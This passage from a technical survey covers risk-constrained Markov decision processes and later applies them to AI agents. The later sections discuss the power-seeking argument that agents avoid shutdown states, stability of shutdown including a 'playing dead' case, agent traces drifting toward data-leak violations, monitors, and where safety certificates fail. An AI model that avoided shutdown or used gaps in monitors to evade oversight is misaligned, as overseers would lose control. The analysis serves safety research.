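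Omidi and colleagues compared the policy that switches once with the stationary policy constructed from the same solution, at 12 levels of required safety between 0.65 and 0.95. The switching policy was better at nine levels, by 0.27% to 15.96%, and equal at the other three. The largest relative gain was at a required safety of 0.9322, where the probability of reaching the port rose from 0.1380 to 0.1600. The largest absolute gain was at a required safety of 0.6692, where the probability rose from 0.6204 to 0.6690.

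These gains are relative to one particular stationary policy. At the required safety of 0.9322, that policy had a risk of 0.0625, below the limit of 0.0678. Other stationary policies might use more of the limit. They can choose which of the about 60 grid points in the shallow water to anchor at, and they can randomise the steering so that the ship enters the shallows more or less often. The robot has neither option, because it can wait only in the state where every run begins. The experiment shows that the standard construction can leave part of the risk limit unused in a realistic problem, but the advantage over the best stationary policy could be smaller than 15.96%.

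The guarantees apply to the ship on the grid and, as Omidi and colleagues note, do not automatically extend to the original ship, whose position varies continuously.

### Risk before and after the draw

An obvious objection to the lottery policy is that it respects the limit only until the draw. A robot that has drawn the detour has a risk of 0.05, and someone who learned the result of the draw could fairly say that this robot exceeds its limit of 0.04. The other optimal policies do this to a smaller extent or not at all:

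| Policy | Goal probability | Risk at the outset | Highest risk at Start after any draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once: always detour (0.8) or always wait (0.2) | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Give up with probability 1/21 at each visit | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| Detour for seven steps, then wait | 0.751 | 0.0395 | 0.0395 |
| Detour for seven steps, for an eighth with probability 0.23, then wait | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

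Under the last two policies, the remaining risk falls after every unsuccessful attempt because fewer attempts are left, so it never exceeds the robot's limit. For this robot, the objection is a reason to choose the time-limited policy over the initial draw, and doing so does not lower the probability of reaching the goal.

The objection is harder to answer when a single attempt exceeds the limit. If the ramp is the only route, a robot that has started to cross has a risk of at least 0.1. A designer who insists on a limit of 0.04 at every moment has to forbid crossing, and the goal probability falls from 0.28 to zero. The right choice depends on the purpose of the limit. An operator who sends out 1,000 such robots under the lottery policy can expect 400 to try to cross, 280 to reach the goal and 40 to fail, which is the number of failures the limit allows. But a passenger on one of the 400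 faces a risk of 0.1, because the 600 robots that stay behind lower only the average risk.

### Haviv's objection

In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv raised a broader objection, which applies even when the agent makes no random draw. Under Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy is still optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv showed that when an expected value is limited, an optimal policy can violate this principle even if it is the only one.

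Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce the example. A run begins in state x. With probability 1/2 it enters a group of states, chain 1, where it stays forever and earns nothing. Otherwise it goes to state y, where the agent chooses between chain 2, which pays 10 dollars per step, and chain 3, which pays 20. The run spends 20% of its time in bad states if it is in chain 1 and 10% if it is in chain 3. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%. Choosing chain 3 would give an expected share of

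0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15,

which is too high, so the agent must choose chain 2. But if the run had begun in y, the agent could have chosen chain 3, with a share of only 10%, and earned twice as much. An agent in y gives up half its income because of time it might have spent in chain 1, although it now knows that it will never go there.

Haviv blamed the form of the limit and preferred a sample-path constraint, which limits the share of time each run spends in bad states. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) had studied such problems, with a limit on long-run average cost that must hold with probability one. A sample-path constraint restores Bellman's principle, but it would rule out every policy in the example when the run begins in x, because half of all runs enter chain 1 and exceed the limit there whatever the agent does. It also cannot express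 a moderate risk limit, because a run that fails spends all its long-run time in the unsafe set and any other run spends none there. Any sample-path limit below 100% therefore forbids all risk, and the robot would have to wait forever.

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy does remain optimal in y, but for a problem with a different limit. The possibility of entering chain 1 has used up part of the original limit. If r is the share still allowed in y, then

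0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × r = 0.125,

so r is 0.05, and chain 3 is too risky. They prove that this holds generally. If a policy and a price for the limit satisfy the usual optimality conditions at the start, the policy is also optimal from every state it can reach, with the same price and an adjusted limit.

The same bookkeeping produces the robot's time-limited policy. Suppose the remaining limit is ρ and the robot tries the detour. The attempt uses 0.01, and the robot is back at Start with probability 0.8, so its new limit is (ρ − 0.01)/0.8. Starting from 0.04, the limit falls as follows:

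| Attempts made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining limit | 0.0400 | 0.0375 | 0.0344 | 0.0305 | 0.0256 | 0.0195 | 0.0119 | 0.0023 |

After seven attempts, the remaining limit is 0.0023, less than the 0.01 that another attempt would use. The robot can make an eighth attempt with probability 0.0023/0.01 = 0.23 and then has to stop. If it instead recomputed its plan with the original limit of 0.04 after every seven steps, it would start seven new attempts each time and never give up, and its risk would be 0.05. Software that replans during a run must therefore carry the remaining limit forward.

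Chong and colleagues doubt that this reply would satisfy Haviv, because the agent's choice still depends on events that can no longer happen. They relate the problem to time consistency, a requirement from the theory of risk-averse planning that rules out such dependence. They also warn that the adjusted limit can become unreasonably loose in states that the agent is unlikely to reach. Suppose the overall risk limit is 0.04, and 99% of runs succeed without any risk while the other 1% reach a dangerous state. The limit in that state is 0.04/0.01 = 4, which no probability can exceed, so the agent could fail there every time and still have an overall risk of only 0.01. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to set a separate limit for the dangerous state.

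*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision* (2023) applies Haviv's objection to the problem of reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set. It recasts the constrained problem as a zero-sum game, and adapts value iteration and Q-learning to solve it. In a game of this kind for the waiting robot, one player would choose the policy and the other the price of risk. The first would try to maximise

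goal probability − λ · (risk − 0.04),

and the second would choose λ to minimise it. At λ = 19, this equals 0.76 for waiting, for the detour and for every mixture of the two, so the game has the correct value. For a fixed price, Bellman's principle holds again, because the price is the same in every state. But the tie means that the price does not determine when the robot should stop. The designer still needs a draw, a step count or a record of the remaining limit.

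## Absorbing-state models of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

A robot that waits forever avoids failure by giving up its task. For some AI systems, though, the designer wants the system to stop, because people need to be able to switch it off. Turner and colleagues modelled shutdown as a state that leads only to itself and argued that agents tend to avoid such states. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), their argument is that entering such a state rules out all other options, so only a very particular reward function makes an agent choose it.

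### Shutdown as a safe state

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down would still do so if its surroundings changed slightly, which matters because tests never reproduce real use exactly. They model shutdown as an absorbing set of "safe states" that the designer chooses, which might include handing control to a human for the rest of the run. These states are the goal set, and the danger is a run that never reaches them.

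Their first theorem concerns agents that nearly maximise a known, discounted reward. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected reward from every state is within ε of the best possible. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe states within N expected steps from any starting state. This condition is weaker than transience, because policies that are not ε-optimal may never reach the safe states.

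Gunter and colleagues compare MDPs using a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action gives similar immediate rewards in both and leads to similar distributions over next states, where the similarity of next states is measured by the same metric. Two MDPs are close if every state in either has a close counterpart in the other. Under the theorem, every (N, ε)-safe MDP has a δ > 0 such that any MDP within δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no other state in the new MDP lies within √δ of a safe state. The theorem gives no formula for δ, so a designer cannot use it directly to judge whether a particular change is small enough.

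The condition about nearby states is necessary. In a counterexample that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead", every transition into the shutdown state leads instead to an imitation of it, from which the agent can return to work with a small probability at each step. Suppose this probability is 0.001, the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The distance between the imitation and real shutdown under the metric is then less than 0.01, because the agent needs 1,000 steps on average to leave and discounting makes rewards that far away almost worthless. Discounting does not affect whether a run ever ends, however. The example resembles a broken off switch more than an agent that feigns shutdown, because the changed MDP has no route to the real shutdown state under any policy, and the agent can choose only whether to leave the imitation.

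The second theorem concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model whose training is complete. A state consists of the model's internal numerical representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model cannot see. An action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Slightly different wording in a user's request moves the states slightly. For small enough changes, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by at most the size of the change times

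[1/(1 − λ)] · [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] · (number of safe states),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions between the states from which shutdown is still possible.

The probability of eventual shutdown can rise suddenly but fall only gradually. If a model would otherwise run forever, a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at each step makes eventual shutdown certain. A gradual fall can still be steep. If the only route to shutdown has probability 0.001 per step, λ is 0.999 and the factor is about a million. Removing that route changes the per-step probability by only 0.001, but it lowers the probability of eventual shutdown from one to zero.

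The bound is also very loose for large models. The size of a change includes the product of half the number of states, the total distance the states move, and b, a limit on how quickly the token probabilities vary with the representation. With 1,000 states, b = 1, λ = 0.8 and one safe state, the theorem can guarantee a fall of at most 0.01 only if each state moves by less than a billionth of a unit. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use. They add that a more capable model will be better at distinguishing tests from real use, which moves its representations of the two further apart.

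Neither theorem rules out an agent resisting shutdown for a while and doing harm before it stops. Any MDP also meets the first definition of safety if every step has a 1/N chance of shutdown, but when N is large, this changes the MDP only slightly and provides little protection.

### How soon an agent causes a violation

In other models, the absorbing state is the failure. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) study sequences of agent actions that look harmless individually, such as reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it to someone outside the organisation. They had the language model Claude Sonnet carry out 40 office and programming tasks with simulated files and tools, usually several times each. This produced 357 traces, or records of runs, averaging 8.3 steps.

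Their state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The 60 possible combinations fall into five risk levels. Reading sensitive data, for example, puts the agent at the mild level. Using the network as well raises it to critical, or to violated if the action is irreversible. "Violated" is absorbing because nobody can unsend an email. From 285 of the traces, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these transition probabilities:

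| From | to safe | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The fifth power of the matrix gives the probability of a violation within five steps. This probability is 46.3% from the mild level and 29.5% from the critical level.

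Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually cause a violation if it runs indefinitely without supervision. The formula B = NR, where N is the fundamental matrix, must give this probability of one because "violated" is the model's only absorbing state and can be reached from every level. The model has no state for a finished task. In the data, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation, but under the model these runs would have led to one later. If the task instead finishes with probability 0.12 before each further step, the probability of an eventual violation from the mild level is 0.44.

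The finite-horizon figures are more informative because they cover periods about as long as the observed runs. Under the matrix above, an agent at the safe level takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, many more than a typical trace contains. Dhodapkar and Pishori advise using the probability within the expected length of the task.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to agent traces, with one absorbing state for success and one for failure, so the probability of eventually reaching each depends on the data. The model assumes that every run ends. To estimate transition probabilities, it adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition, which gives each state some chance of leading to success or failure, even if the real agent sometimes gets stuck in a loop.

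The 46.3% figure is an average over very different tasks:

| Type of task | Traces | Traces with a violation | Violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67%, depending on the level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any level |

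The mild level appears more dangerous than the critical one partly because mild states occur mostly in the riskier types of task. The labels may also exaggerate the danger of communication tasks, because they depend on which tools the agent used and not on what it wrote. An email can count as a violation even if the agent removed all the confidential details.

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that uses a separate chain for each type of task and raises an alarm when the probability of a violation is too high. On 72 test traces, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe traces. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe traces. But the monitor was given the type of task, which is enough by itself for a similar result, so the chain mainly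 adds the timing of the alarm. In the full data, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe traces (12%).

### Certificates for tool-using agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the risk of any agent that works behind a given shield, rather than estimating the risk of one agent. Its model replaces the transcript, the full record of prompts, tool calls and replies, with a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether an irreversible call has taken place. Ten such facts give at most 1,024 states. The model's actions are types of tool call.

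The model has two kinds of absorbing state, unsafe and safe. A harmful, irreversible call leads to an unsafe state. The HALT action, which the shield always allows, leads with certainty to a safe state in which a human takes over. The safe state resembles the "stopped" state used to model giving up as a separate outcome.

Baheri and Wei use logs of earlier runs to compute the largest risk of entering an unsafe state within T steps, under any transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. They prove that, with a chosen confidence such as 95% over the random draw of the logs, this value is an upper bound on the risk for every agent that uses only permitted actions, even if the agent randomises or uses its entire transcript. The designer can therefore replace the language model without recomputing the bound.

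The guarantee requires that

- the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action;
- harm is irreversible, and HALT always works;
- the environment responds in the same way to every agent;
- the designer has listed every possible result of each action, though not its probability.

It covers only the kinds of harm the designer has defined, and only for T steps. It also does not ensure that the agent will finish its task, since a shield that allows only HALT has a certified risk of zero.

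### The Markov assumption

A language model chooses each action from its whole transcript, and its environment does not come divided into states. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) points out that web pages and terminal outputs are unstructured text. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) notes that treating the whole transcript as the state satisfies the Markov property, because nothing in the past is left out. But then almost no state occurs twice. If an agent can choose among 20 tool calls at each step, there are about 26 billion possible sequences of eight calls, too many to estimate their transition probabilities from a few hundred traces.

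Gunter and colleagues accept an enormous number of states and propose including an agent's memory in the state where necessary. The other models group many transcripts into one state. The groups form a Markov chain if all members of a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) credits this condition, called lumpability, to Kemeny and Snell. It is stricter than the standard in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), which requires only that an agent perform as well with the compact state as with the full history. A summary may meet that standard even if it omits facts relevant to the agent's risk.

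Counts from complete runs can give the right eventual probabilities from the starting state but the wrong finite-horizon probabilities, which SafetyDrift relies on. Suppose an observer of the robot that always crosses cannot tell Start from Ramp and records both as "under way". Over many runs, each step from "under way" leads to the goal with probability 0.35, to failure with probability 0.05 and back to "under way" with probability 0.6. The resulting chain gives the correct eventual risk of failure, 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. But it gives a 0.05 risk of failing in the first step, when the true risk is zero, and a 0.36 probability of still being under way after two steps, when the true probability is 0.2.

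Two tests can reveal the problem. One compares observed two-step transitions with the square of the one-step matrix (0.2 and 0.36 for this robot). *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this test to modes of reasoning inferred from language models and finds that the observed transitions fit a Markov chain better than randomly reordered ones do. The other checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is known.

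Dhodapkar and Pishori ran the second test, and it rejected their model (p < 0.001). The current risk level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised accuracy to 81.6%, and adding the level before that raised it to 83.6%. They kept the simpler model because it is faster and because a monitor that also used the previous level had the same detection and false-alarm rates. Since the type of task nearly determines those rates, comparing them is a weak test of whether the probabilities are right. Measuring the share of new runs that lead to a violation within five steps of reaching the mild level would check the 46.3% more directly.

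*Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows that some tests can miss violations of the Markov assumption. On 15 sets of artificial traces in which the next state depended on the previous two, a test of how long successful runs took detected no violations, while a comparison of models with one and two steps of memory detected violations in all 15. The paper uses only simulated traces and leaves raw agent records to future work. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) fit a similar chain to household agents and self-driving software, and name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results. Their error bounds account for having too few traces but not for a poor choice of states.

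Baheri and Wei need a weaker assumption than a Markov chain such as SafetyDrift's requires. The chain's transition probabilities include the agent's policy, so the Markov property can fail when the agent uses its history. Baheri and Wei use an MDP that does not fix the policy, so only the environment's response must be Markov.

Baheri and Wei tested this assumption in two simulated environments, a grid and a file system. Among 175 state-action pairs with enough data, they found none in which the previous state affected the next one. When they removed the fact recording whether the agent had obtained confirmation for a change, 4 of the 7 testable pairs in the file system failed. The test can detect a missing fact, but they stress that it cannot prove that the list of facts is complete. It checks only one state back and covers only actions that appear in the logs.

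They also calculate how much a small violation could raise the certified risk. If the next-state probabilities for transcripts with the same state differ by at most η in total, the risk rises by at most Tη/2. In the file system, T was 10 and the largest measured difference was 0.08, which is no more than chance would produce. A real difference of that size could add as much as 0.4 to the risk, which the certificate is meant to keep below 0.05. Logs that pass the test may therefore still be too small to rule out a dependence that would invalidate the guarantee.
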